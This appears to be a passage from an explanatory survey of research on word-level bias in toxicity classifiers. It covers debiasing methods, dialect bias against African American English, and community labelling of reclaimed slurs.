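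The evidence of bias weakened but remained very strong for two of the three datasets. The researchers express this evidence as the probability that such a difference would arise by chance, which shows how certain the bias is but not how large. Smaller models they trained from scratch on the reweighted data were biased on all three datasets, so pretraining can't be the whole explanation.

They give two other reasons why reweighting can fall short. First, extra weight doesn't make the unusual examples any more varied. To even out the labels for "nobody", each of the 13 exceptions would have to count about 360 times as much as an ordinary pair, and there would still be only 13 of them. Second, reweighting single words made longer expressions less balanced. In a sample of 200 two-word sequences from the same dataset, the average imbalance rose from 0.059 to 0.122. A model can relearn a word's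 old association from the sequences that contain it.

The first explanation is a reason to add new texts, as Dixon and colleagues did, rather than give more weight to the few harmless mentions already in a collection. The second is harder to apply to toxicity, because if 4,000 words in a toxicity dataset were balanced, they would include words like "idiot", which do cause toxic labels. Balancing only a few dozen identity terms should disturb other expressions much less. But "gay" could become neutral while a phrase containing it stayed correlated with the toxic label, and checking single words afterwards would miss this.

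## Which fixes suit words that do carry offence?

A good classifier's score should stay the same when another group's name replaces "gay", but it should be able to change when another word replaces "idiot". In the invented corpus, most toxic comments containing "idiot" became harmless when the word was replaced, and 40 of 100 harmless comments stayed harmless when it was added. A good classifier would therefore count the word as evidence of toxicity but let the rest of the comment outweigh it. Some researchers think even this gives a single word too much influence.

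### How much should one word count?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ

where y is one of two labels and xᵢ is the presence of a word. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are favourable, but a competent reader knows that people also use it sarcastically or after "not", and doesn't judge a review by that word alone. On this view, a model that relies on the correlation has learned how often reviewers use certain phrases, which is different from learning how words combine into meaning.

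Eisenstein relaxes the condition from an even split to independence, meaning that the presence of the word should not change the odds of the label. In the invented corpus, adding 274 harmless comments with "idiot" would achieve this. The share of comments with "idiot" that are toxic would fall from 90 per cent to about 14 per cent, the same as for comments with neither word. The word's weight in the two-word classifier would fall to zero, so the classifier would miss all 45 toxic comments that contain it. Removing the weight of "gay" through balancing also made the classifier miss toxic comments, but a fuller classifier could still catch those through words such as "disgusting". In 36 of the 45 toxic comments with "idiot", no other word was enough to make the comment toxic, so a fuller classifier would have to learn the difference between "you idiot" and "I was an idiot" from the combinations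 of words alone.

Gardner and colleagues explain such correlations with a model of biased data collection. A person draws examples from a balanced source and, whenever a word appears with the unexpected label, discards the example with probability r. Of the remaining examples that contain the word, a share of 1/(2 − r) have the expected label. If 90 per cent of them were labelled toxic, the collector would have discarded eight of every nine harmless uses, and collecting more data in the same way would not help. The researchers claim only that real data collection has a similar outcome, not that people work this way. For insults, though, the model gives the wrong cause, since harmless uses of "you idiot" are rare mainly because people seldom write them. Eisenstein also objects that Gardner and colleagues attribute these correlations too narrowly to biased annotators.

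Eisenstein's own argument uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. If reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts praise, although swapping the two foods would leave the sentiment of any review unchanged. The grammar can also produce these four reviews equally often:

| Review | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| "The pizza was delicious" | favourable |
| "The pizza wasn't disappointing" | favourable |
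| "The pizza was disappointing" | unfavourable |
| "The pizza wasn't delicious" | unfavourable |

"Delicious" and "wasn't" each appear once with each label, so neither word predicts the sentiment by itself, yet replacing either one reverses it. The data satisfy Gardner and colleagues' condition perfectly, but the label still depends on every verb and adjective. Such a balance would be extremely rare in real language, because it disappears if people negate praise more often than complaints. Eisenstein adds that it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but hard to imagine reviewers who think "amazing" is a criticism. We can therefore expect the correlation between "amazing" and praise to hold in new places. The correlation between "you idiot" and toxicity probably holds too, but the share of mentions of gay people that are abusive varies greatly between forums.

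Joshi and colleagues reply more directly to Gardner and colleagues. They argue that if a word has a high probability of necessity, the label depends on it, so the model's output should too. Relying on the word is a fault only when the model ignores other words it also needs. That can happen because the training data link the word too closely to the label, or because the model never learned how the word combines with others, as in a double negative. For "idiot", the remedies would be more training examples that use the word harmlessly and a model that can learn from them.

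The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues concede that using "amazing" helps a model classify reviews accurately, and call it a red herring only if the aim is a machine that understands how people express sentiment. Comment filtering needs accuracy, which favours keeping the weight on "idiot". Their warning still applies when a classifier moves to a new community, because a model that relies on harmless swearing being rare will make many mistakes where friends routinely swear at each other.

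In *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026) assume that a post is hateful because of its author's motivation, and treat openly abusive or veiled wording as a matter of style. Their classifier, CADET, separates its representation of a post into motivation, target, style and setting. It predicts hate from the motivation, and training penalises it if switching the style changes the prediction. On posts whose style differed from the training data, it averaged a macro F1 of 0.81, a relative improvement of 13 per cent on the best earlier method. Macro F1 gives hateful and harmless posts equal weight. The approach makes sense for hate speech, since a hateful post can still be hateful after its writer removes every slur. It suits a general toxicity label less well, because in "you idiot" the wording is the offence. It also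 aims to catch veiled hate, which is a different problem from leaving harmless swearing unflagged.

### Balancing and erasing features that a model needs

Joshi and colleagues tested what happens when developers treat a necessary feature as irrelevant. Their models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The irrelevant feature was a double exclamation mark the researchers had planted. The necessary one was *lexical overlap*, the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first. If "the doctor was paid by the actor" is true, so is "the actor paid the doctor", but if "teacher" replaces "actor" in the second sentence, it no longer follows from the first. However, two sentences can share all their words and still mean different things.

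For each feature, the researchers divided the data into two groups, such as pairs with high and low overlap, and made all three labels equally common within each. They then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. The exclamation mark made little difference. But a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially where the second sentence followed from the first, even though overlap had not predicted the label during training.

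Their explanation is that the groups require different knowledge. For pairs with high overlap, a model may only need to know that "the whole week" and "the entire week" mean the same, while for pairs with low overlap it may have to know that northern Canada is cold. Balancing the labels can't supply kinds of examples the model has never seen. The comparison is a little unfair, since adding an exclamation mark to a sentence changes nothing else in it, while pairs with high and low overlap differ in many ways. Real words that only correlate with a label, such as "gay", also tend to appear alongside certain other words.

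The researchers then tried to erase each feature from the model's internal representation. The method finds a direction in the representation that a simple classifier can use to detect the feature, removes that direction, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, the classifier could largely no longer detect overlap, and the model's accuracy had fallen sharply on high-overlap pairs in which the second sentence did not follow from the first. Erasing the exclamation mark had no significant effect on accuracy. Joshi and colleagues conclude that erasing a necessary feature also destroys the combinations it forms with other features.

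Balancing leaves such a feature in the representation. The researchers measured how easily a simple classifier could read off each feature, with higher scores meaning easier. After balancing, the score for the exclamation mark fell from 47.6 to 10.2, while the score for overlap went from 3.5 to 3.6. They saw the same pattern in artificial sequences of ten numbers. When a 2 reversed the label, it stayed easy to detect even in data where it did not predict the label by itself. When the 2 was irrelevant, it became harder to detect as its correlation with the label weakened. So if an auditor finds that a repaired toxicity classifier still registers swear words, that does not show that the repair failed.

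Necessary features also need different tests. Replacing "idiot" should change the toxicity score, so a tester needs both toxic and harmless comments that contain the word. Those comments inevitably differ in other ways, which can affect the results. For example, the same RoBERTa-large model was tested on whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs that shared many words but where the second sentence did not follow, it was right 93.6 per cent of the time with ordinary data and 56.2 per cent with a specially written test set. Much of the gap may come from grammar in the special test set that was rare in the model's training data.

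None of these experiments involved toxic language, but applying their results to insults seems a reasonable inference. Like negation, "idiot" has a high probability of necessity. Its probability of sufficiency is also high, at 0.60 in the invented corpus. Losing the word would probably harm a classifier at least as much as losing "not" harms a model.

### Training a model away from swear words

Zhou and colleagues tried something close to this on the Founta tweets. They used a method similar to product of experts, in which a weak model takes over the unwanted cues during training. Here the weak model saw only how many swear words a tweet contained, while the main one, RoBERTa-large, read the whole tweet. The two models made a joint prediction:

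p̂ = softmax( log p + g(x) · log b )

Here p holds the main model's probabilities for the two labels, b holds the weak model's, and g(x) is a learned number that sets how far to trust the weak model on tweet x. The softmax turns the sums back into probabilities. After training, the researchers kept only the main model. In another version, the weak model also counted slurs and identity terms.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Harmless tweets flagged: identity terms | Slurs | Swear words |
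|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 94.2% | 10.2% | 85.7% | 64.7% |
| against swear words | 89.7% | 14.0% | 85.7% | 43.7% |
| against all three groups | 90.4% | 11.2% | 71.4% | 44.6% |

The fall in the false positive rate from 64.7 to 43.7 per cent amounts to only about 45 fewer false positives on tweets with swear words. The test set had 3,236 such tweets, and the correlation with toxicity implies that only about 220 of them were harmless. Over the whole test set of 12,893 tweets, the classifier made about 590 more mistakes.

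Most of the damage seems to be missed abuse. For the version trained against all three groups, the F1 score on tweets with swear words fell from 97.3 to 90.4. Together with the false positive rates, this implies that it missed about 450 of some 3,000 toxic tweets with swear words, up from about 20. The exchange was a bad one on these tweets, though it might be worthwhile on a forum where most swearing is friendly.

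Zhou and colleagues checked whether the main model had simply trained badly. Accuracy returned to about 94.2 per cent when they let the weak model take part in the predictions again, so the main model had lacked the information from the listed words. Some of the lost accuracy may not be a real loss, because the labels contain errors. In one tweet labelled toxic, the writer uses the word "piss" in a mild complaint about being annoying, and a classifier that correctly labels the tweet non-toxic is marked wrong.

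Of the 553 test tweets with a slur, almost certainly only 14 were harmless, so the apparent improvement of 14 points came from two tweets. A rate of 85.7 per cent is 12 out of 14, and 71.4 per cent is 10 out of 14. The 83.3 per cent in the same comparison fits an average over three runs in which the model flagged 12, 12 and 11 of the 14. Even for the untreated model, 12 out of 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 57 to 98 per cent. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the tweets of Davidson and colleagues, the rate fell from 57.1 to 42.9 per cent for slurs and rose from 63.6 to 72.7 per cent for swear words, but a single tweet could account for either change.

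The false positive rate on identity terms rose from 10.2 to 14.0 per cent after training against swear words, an increase of about a dozen tweets. A model that learns to rely less on swear words may rely more on other words that predict the label, including identity terms. But results differ by more than a point between runs, so the increase is too small to prove this.

The researchers also tried training without a word list, using only the third of the tweets that were hardest for an earlier model. This kept accuracy at 94.5 per cent and reduced the false positive rate for tweets with identity terms to 6.3 per cent. The rate fell only to 62.0 per cent for tweets with swear words and did not change for those with slurs.

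Training against the listed words had one clear benefit. Zhou and colleagues tested the models on 3,000 sentences that people had written to fool classifiers. The 300 toxic ones contain almost no swear words, and one is a remark that the French people who make cheese smell. All the models did poorly on these sentences, but those trained against swear words did better than the ordinary model, because a classifier that can't rely on swear words has to learn other signs of abuse.

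### Subtracting what a word does by itself

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) object in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* that such methods discard the useful influence of offensive words along with the misleading influence. They call a word's influence misleading when it affects the prediction without context, and useful when it acts in combination with the rest of the text. Their causal graph has four parts: the full text X, the listed words in it B, a representation E that combines the two, and the prediction Y. Arrows run from X and B to E, and from each of X, B and E to Y.

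The misleading influence follows the path B → Y, and the useful influence follows B → E → Y. "Causal" is used here in the model's sense, so the arrow from B to Y represents how the words alone affect the classifier's score.

The classifier has a branch for each of the three arrows that lead to Y. To estimate what the words do alone, Lu and colleagues replace the outputs of the other two branches with constants, which they mark with an asterisk, and leave the word branch running. They then subtract:

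TE = Y(e, x, b) − Y(e\*, x\*, b\*)

NDE = Y(e\*, x\*, b) − Y(e\*, x\*, b\*)

TIE = TE − NDE = Y(e, x, b) − Y(e\*, x\*, b)

The new score, TIE, is the total effect of the text (TE) minus the direct effect of the listed words (NDE).

Suppose, for simplicity, that the branches' raw scores add up and the constants are zero. The word branch gives "idiot" +2 in every comment, while the other two branches together give +3 to "you idiot" and −2 to "I was an idiot to leave my umbrella on the train". The totals of 5 and 0 correspond to scores of 0.99 and 0.50, so the umbrella remark is on the verge of being flagged. Subtracting the word branch's 2 leaves 3 and −2, or scores of 0.95 and 0.12. The insult still scores as toxic because of the context in which "idiot" appears. The researchers combine the branches with a more complicated formula, but they subtract the word branch's effect for the same purpose.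 They also stop errors in the word branch from changing the shared part of the network, so that that part doesn't learn to judge the words in isolation.

They tested the method on the same tweets with the same word list, and reran Zhou and colleagues' method for comparison. The last column shows F1 on 6,000 written sentences from the collection that Zhou and colleagues had used, averaged over both labels in proportion to their frequency:

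| Method, with RoBERTa-large | Overall accuracy | Harmless tweets flagged: identity terms | Slurs | Swear words | F1 on written sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 94.2% | 10.2% | 85.7% | 64.7% | 82.2 |
| training against listed words, rerun | 91.7% | 6.9% | 78.6% | 56.1% | 85.4 |
| subtraction | 94.2% | 3.8% | 78.6% | 58.5% | 86.4 |

Accuracy did not fall, which is the main advantage over Zhou and colleagues' method. On tweets with swear words, the classifier made about 13 fewer false positives and missed only a few more toxic tweets. But it still flagged more than half of the harmless tweets in that group. The improvement on slurs came from a single tweet, since 78.6 per cent is 11 out of 14.

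The rerun also gives reason for caution about such results. Lu and colleagues report that they followed all of Zhou and colleagues' settings, yet the same method left the rate for swear words at 56.1 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent in the original experiment. That 11.5-point difference is larger than the 6-point improvement from subtraction.

The method was meant to preserve the useful influence of offensive words, but its largest gain was on identity terms. A version with only the combined branch and no subtraction barely improved on the ordinary model, so most of the improvement came from the subtraction. On tweets with identity terms, false positives became rarer, but F1 fell from 89.8 to 86.7, a drop that overall accuracy does not show. This implies that the classifier missed nearly 60 of the roughly 280 toxic tweets with such a term, up from about 25.

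On the written sentences, accuracy rose only from 92.2 to 92.3 per cent. Only 600 of the 6,000 sentences are toxic, so a classifier that labelled every sentence non-toxic would be right 90 per cent of the time. The increase in F1 is a better sign that the new classifier recognised more abuse without swear words.

Subtraction can also go too far. One tweet, labelled toxic, comforts the victim of a theft and calls the thief a scumbag. The ordinary model flagged it, but both debiased models passed it. Lu and colleagues count this as an error and suggest that "scumbag" is too mild an insult to be flagged after subtraction, though some readers would not call the tweet toxic. They also acknowledge that their method depends on its word list, which may not match the cues a classifier has learned. The list does not distinguish "gay" from the worst swear words, and the method relies on the context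 branches to restore whatever weight each word deserves.

### Sorting the words first

Developers can avoid weakening offensive words by leaving them out of the repair. Ramponi and Tonelli did this with the help of their annotators' labels, which divided the most predictive words into four groups:

| | Refers to a minority | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or typical of hateful texts ("authentic") | slurs | "kill", "dumb", "disgusting" |
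| Not expected to signal hate ("spurious") | "muslim", "women" | "people", "country", "kids" |

The annotators saw each item in five sample posts. The researchers then kept the authentic words in the training data and either removed the spurious ones or *masked* them, replacing them all with one marker that never appears in the test data. The marker showed where a word had been, which kept BERT from shifting the missing word's weight onto its neighbours.

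Masking the spurious identity terms reduced false positives on all four platforms:

| Platform | Harmless posts with identity terms flagged, before and after masking | Macro F1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 11.3% → 7.5% | 75.8 → 76.4 |
| Twitter | 11.0% → 5.4% | 68.8 → 66.7 |
| Gab | 31.4% → 13.6% | 71.3 → 69.7 |
| Stormfront | 15.7% → 9.9% | 78.3 → 76.4 |

False positives also fell when the researchers trained on one platform and tested on another, but F1 usually fell too. They describe this as a trade-off between fairness and robustness. Removing the words affected false positives less than masking them did.

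The loss of about two points or less is small compared with the loss from Zhou and colleagues' method, although the datasets and measures differ. Ramponi and Tonelli did not try removing the authentic words as well, so their experiments can't show how much accuracy the sorting preserved. Lu and colleagues used masking as a comparison on the Founta tweets, and the "biased tokens" they masked included insults. Accuracy fell only from 94.2 to 93.7 per cent, and false positives on swear words only from 64.7 to 61.8 per cent. Lu and colleagues suggest that the classifier retained information about the words from its original training on web text and could use it when the words reappeared in the test data.

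Removing the other spurious words, such as "people", had mixed effects. In the classifier trained on tweets, it raised false positives on identity terms from 11.0 to 13.8 per cent on Twitter and from 40.2 to 54.2 per cent on Stormfront. Taking away one group of cues may have made the model rely more on another, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. But in the classifier trained on Gab posts, the rate on Gab fell slightly, from 31.4 to 30.0 per cent.

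Sorting also doesn't help with harmless uses of the authentic words, which it leaves uncorrected. These words include "hate" and "racist", which people often use to complain about hatred and racism. A classifier that learned to flag these words will keep flagging those complaints.

Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, consider sorting by hand impractical for large collections or many platforms. They also point out that applying Joshi and colleagues' definition of spuriousness would require an unbiased classifier. Their own measure, relative spuriousness, compares classifiers trained on different datasets. They remove a feature from hateful texts and record how far the hate score falls, both for a classifier trained on the dataset in question and on average across classifiers trained on each of nine datasets. A large fall for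 the first classifier but a small average fall suggests that the feature's link to hate is specific to that dataset.

By this measure, "idiot" should count as legitimate, because classifiers trained on almost any collection would react to it. But "gay" would also count as legitimate if every collection shared the same bias. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using the measure only for sentence patterns such as "Trump is". They found identity terms separately, by ranking words and then using a program that recognises names of groups. They had GPT-3 write harmless sentences with the identity terms and rephrase sentences that contained the patterns. Classifiers trained on the results averaged a macro F1 of 86.4 over the nine datasets, compared with 85.3 for removing suspect words and 84.6 for masking them. The gain is small, and average F1 doesn't measure whether the classifiers kept the right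 weight on insults.

### Editing texts until the label changes

A classifier can also learn what a word does in context from pairs of texts that differ as little as possible but have different labels. An editor might change the toxic "you're an idiot" to the non-toxic "you're a doctor" or "I'm an idiot". The first edit teaches the classifier that the word "idiot" matters, and the second that it also matters who is called an idiot.

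Gardner and colleagues worked out when edits of this sort remove the correlation between single words and labels. Under strong assumptions, which they admit human editors can't fully meet, the practical target is for the edit to have changed the label in half of the edited texts that contain a given word. In a set of yes-or-no questions, the median across words was 43 per cent, and most of the correlations disappeared from the edited questions. In a set of film reviews, editors had changed the label every time, and words in the edited reviews were as strongly correlated with the labels as before. Presumably someone who turns a good review into a bad one replaces "amazing" with a word like "awful", so "amazing" remains a sign of praise.

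That result is not a failure for a developer who wants to keep the weight of "idiot". The danger is that the classifier gives such a word too much weight, which would explain the extra false positives in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. The researchers tested BERT, trained with and without edited texts, on posts that contain gendered words, identity terms or slurs, and on HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short test cases for hate speech classifiers.

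| Task and test | Harmless texts flagged, without and with edits | Sexist or hateful texts missed, without and with edits |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism, posts | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |
| Hate speech, posts | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |

In three of the four tests, the classifier trained on edited texts flagged more texts, both toxic and harmless, much as it would have with a lower threshold. F1 rose in all four, so the edits helped overall, but part of the improvement would have meant wrongly flagging more people who mention their own group harmlessly.

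A likely explanation is that the sexism data contained only edits that made sexist texts harmless. If editors do this by replacing "women" with "people", then "women" appears only in the sexist version of each pair, which makes the word itself look like the problem. The word may have been necessary for the sexism in those sentences, but it is far from sufficient.

The hate speech data had edits in both directions, and 55 per cent of them changed words that express feeling. On HateCheck, the classifier trained on these edits made fewer errors of both kinds than the one trained without them. It correctly passed sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", which the other classifier had flagged. An edit that changes "despise" to "adore" keeps the name of the group in both versions, so the classifier has to use the verb to tell them apart.

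The researchers then compared edits to the core words, such as gendered terms, with other kinds of edit, such as adding a negation. On further posts from the original sexism data, classifiers trained with core edits flagged 29 per cent of the harmless texts, and those trained with other edits flagged 27 per cent. With an equal mixture of the two, the rate was 25 per cent, still above the 21 per cent for classifiers trained without edits.

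For insults, the most useful edits would keep the word and change who or what it refers to. Joshi and colleagues suggest collecting edits that control for one feature, so that a model's dependence on it can match its real probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, but they leave open how best to train on those edits. Editors building such pairs for "idiot" would need many harmless uses of the word, and offensive words are rarely used harmlessly in the Founta tweets.

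## What if the offence depends on who is speaking?

The fixes described so far change how much weight a classifier puts on certain words but leave the training labels unchanged, so they only help if those labels are right. But some words are insulting from one speaker and friendly from another, and raters usually see neither the speaker nor the setting.

The problem also arises without slurs in African American English, a dialect that many African Americans speak and that people often use on social media to signal a cultural identity. Its speakers can say "I saw his ass yesterday" to mean "I saw him yesterday", without meaning to be rude. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective API gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 0.95 and the second 0.06. Readers would disagree about whether "ass" makes the sentence toxic, depending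 on whether they know the dialect.

### Dialect and the label "toxic"

Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with a program that other researchers had built from US census figures and 60 million tweets with known locations. The program uses a tweet's words to calculate the probability that the tweet is in African American English. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and about 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the Founta dataset.

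These correlations don't prove that the raters were wrong. Davidson and colleagues kept only tweets that contained a listed term, and selecting tweets this way can create a link between dialect and offence. A real difference in what people wrote could also create one. Sap and colleagues assume that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average, and say that testing this would take a deep understanding of how communities use profanity.

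They then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the Davidson tweets labelled 46 per cent of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 per cent of those in white-aligned English, the program's name for the English typical of mostly white areas. Yet its accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94 per cent against 88. Both results can be true only if at most about one in eight of the African American English tweets had a label other than "offensive". A developer who compared only the accuracy figures would conclude that the classifier worked better for Black users.

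Single words explain little of this pattern. The researchers recalculated the correlations after removing all tweets containing a particular word, one word at a time, and almost all the correlations remained. The exception was in the Founta tweets, where the correlation between the dialect and the label "hateful" fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "-a". Black speakers often use this form among themselves. Removing those tweets slightly raised the dialect's correlation with the label "abusive". A developer could therefore correct the weight of that one word and still have a classifier that treats the dialect as a sign of abuse.

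### Telling raters about the speaker

To find out whether missing information about the speaker affects the labels, Sap and colleagues had 1,351 tweets from the two collections labelled again under three conditions. One group of workers saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw that the author was probably Black, a guess based on the dialect. Five workers in each group rated each tweet. For the tweets in African American English, they answered "yes" this often:

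| What the raters saw | Could be offensive to anyone | Offensive to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| the tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| the tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| the tweet and the author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Raters judged the same tweets less harshly when they knew more about who was speaking. This is good evidence that part of the original label came from not knowing the speaker. The one exception was that the effect of knowing the dialect on whether raters were offended themselves was too small to be statistically clear. The wording of the question had an even larger effect than the extra information. When raters saw only the tweet, asking whether it was "offensive to you" instead of "offensive to anyone" lowered the share of "yes" answers by almost 16 points.

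The experiment doesn't show that the milder ratings are correct. Raters in the second and third groups read that certain words, including the n-word with "-a" and the suffix "-ass", are considered harmless in African American English or when Black people use them, and may simply have applied that rule. Sap and colleagues add that about 75 per cent of the workers were white and that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. No speakers of the dialect supplied reference ratings. Garg and colleagues warn that telling raters an author's race can strengthen their biases.

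Toxicity labels also depend on the raters' attitudes. Raters with more racist beliefs tend to overlook anti-Black language. They are also more likely to rate African American English as toxic, according to *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), which *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites. Both kinds of error harm Black people. The 2021 study recommends considering raters' views on racism and free speech when using their labels.

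### Changing the labels after the fact

Zhou and colleagues tested whether correcting labels works better than debiasing a model trained on the old ones. They assumed that a tweet in African American English and its equivalent in white-aligned English should have the same label. If raters called the original toxic but the equivalent seems harmless, the original's label may be a mistake.

No translation program for the two varieties existed, so they gave the language model GPT-3 four example pairs and asked it to translate the tweets. One tweet invited readers to retweet "if you fuck with this", which means "if you like this", and GPT-3 translated it that way. A classifier then judged each translation. Of the 8,260 tweets in the dialect with the label "toxic", 954 had translations that the classifier passed, and the researchers changed the label of those tweets to harmless. They trained a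 new RoBERTa-large model on the corrected data and compared it with models debiased in other ways:

| Training | Harmless tweets in the dialect flagged | Tweets by Black authors flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| against dialect, with a weak model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| on the hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
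| on the corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

The last two columns come from a separate sample of 12,000 tweets whose authors had reported their race. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the comparison assumes that Black and white authors write toxic tweets equally often.

Changing about 12 per cent of the toxic labels in the dialect removed about a quarter of the false positives, more than any debiasing method, though it beat the best of them by only one point. The advantage is clearer in the sample with known authors. Training on the hardest tweets lowered the rates for both groups but left Black authors 1.8 times as likely to be flagged, slightly worse than the original 1.7. Correcting the labels lowered the ratio to 1.5.

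With the corrected labels, the overall F1 score fell from 92.3 to 91.6. Some of that drop may come from better predictions being counted as errors, because the test tweets still had their original labels.

Zhou and colleagues strongly advise against using this method in practice. They point out that GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English and might add toxic language of its own. GPT-3 could also make a toxic tweet look harmless by softening it. If it translated "you idiot" as "you're mistaken", the procedure would treat the insult as a feature of the dialect. The classifier that judged the translations had also learned from the same faulty labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84 per cent on average. At that rate, they would dispute about 150 of the 954 changes. Zhou and colleagues recommend translations written by people and raters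 who speak the dialect.

### When the text isn't enough

A correct label for every tweet would still leave a difficulty with words whose meaning depends on the speaker. Suppose that 100 posts on a forum have exactly the same wording and contain a reclaimed slur. Members of the group it targets wrote 80 of them, and 8 of these are toxic. Outsiders wrote the other 20, and 18 of these are toxic. The share of toxic posts for a given text is an average over possible speakers:

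p(toxic | text) = Σₛ p(toxic | text, s) × p(s | text)

where s is the speaker's group. Here it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. On another forum, where outsiders wrote 80 of the 100 posts, the same text would be toxic 74 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 0.5, three classifiers would make these errors on the first forum:

| What the classifier learned from | Harmless posts flagged | Toxic posts missed |
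|---|---|---|
| the text, with labels from raters who assumed an outsider | 74 | 0 |
| the text, with correct labels | 0 | 26 |
| the text and the speaker's group, with correct labels | 2 | 8 |

Correcting the labels stops the classifier from silencing the group, but the classifier then misses every hostile use of the text, because no choice of weights can separate posts with identical wording. With the speaker's group as an input, it still makes ten errors, because members can insult each other and outsiders can quote a slur harmlessly. Joshi and colleagues' formulas for the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency have the same limitation. They hold the rest of the text fixed but don't account for the speaker, so the probability of sufficiency of a reclaimed slur is an average that may fit neither members nor outsiders.

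Often, however, the wording is enough to show whether a sentence is hateful. HateCheck contains the hateful sentence "That's only natural for a queer like you" and the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights", and most readers could tell them apart without knowing who wrote them. Yet the four models in the original HateCheck study classified only about 18 to 40 per cent of the harmless reclaimed slurs correctly, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, while they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. The likely reason is that training data contain plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs, so more examples of friendly slurs would help with sentences like these.

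*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also cites a study in which a widely used toxicity service rated the accounts of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The performers use mock insults with each other, partly to practise coping with real hostility.

### Asking members of the community

An obvious way to get better labels is to ask the people a slur targets. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) did this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, using 100 posts for each of three words: the n-word, the b-word ("bitch") and the f-word (here, a slur for gay men). They recruited 21 raters through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and each rater judged posts containing a word that their own community has reclaimed.

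The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. A value of 0.80 counts as high.

| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur reclaimed, if the author is a member? | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Is it derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Should a model report the post, if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
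| Should a model report the post, if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

The raters disagreed even when they knew which group the author belonged to, so knowing a speaker's identity isn't enough to determine what the speaker meant. Chance and colleagues conclude that a community has no single view of these words and that developers shouldn't treat disagreement as error. Their interviews with seven of the raters support this. One trans rater thought gay men had reclaimed the f-word, and didn't feel entitled to use it.

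But some of the disagreement probably comes from missing context, not different values. The posts came without threads or profiles, and the researchers deliberately gave the raters no training. One post said that "bitches" wanted "a lemonade moment so bad". One reader took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who made an album called *Lemonade*, while another saw no meaning in it. The lowest value in the table may also be misleading. If nearly all the raters would report the n-word from an outsider, their answers vary little, and alpha can be close to zero despite broad agreement.

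A larger collection suggests that raters can agree more than this. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes 4,983 posts labelled for whether terms related to LGBTQ+ people were reclaimed. Five native speakers judged each post, and the researchers tried to balance raters who identified as LGBTQ+ with those who did not. Alpha was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English. Only the Italian and Spanish posts came with the posters' profile descriptions. This fits with context helping raters agree, although the collections also differ in language, source and raters.

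Chance and colleagues also compared the community's answers with Perspective API's score for attacks on identity. They calculated the average gap between the score and the share of raters who would report the post. For the n-word, the gap was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not. As Hartmann and colleagues warn, a Perspective score isn't meant to equal a share of people. Still, the same scores matched the raters' answers much better when the author was assumed not to be Black, and no post with the n-word scored below 0.40. For the b-word, which outsiders use more freely, the gaps were similar, at 0.18 and 0.22.

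### Telling a model that reclaimed slurs are allowed

Developers can change the instructions of some newer systems without retraining them. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether changing the instructions helps with the same 300 posts. They tested four general-purpose language models and four *guard models*, which developers train or prompt to judge whether text breaks a content policy. They compared each system's answer, "reclaimed" or "derogatory", with the majority view of the community raters.

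Plain accuracy would be misleading, because about 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed and a system that always said "reclaimed" would be right 59 per cent of the time. Chance and Chang therefore used Cohen's kappa, which compares two sets of labels:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the two agree, and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. For the system that labels every post "reclaimed", both are 0.59, so kappa is 0. A system that labels 59 per cent of posts "reclaimed" and agrees with the community on 66 per cent of all posts would have a kappa of about 0.30, because chance alone would produce agreement on about 52 per cent.

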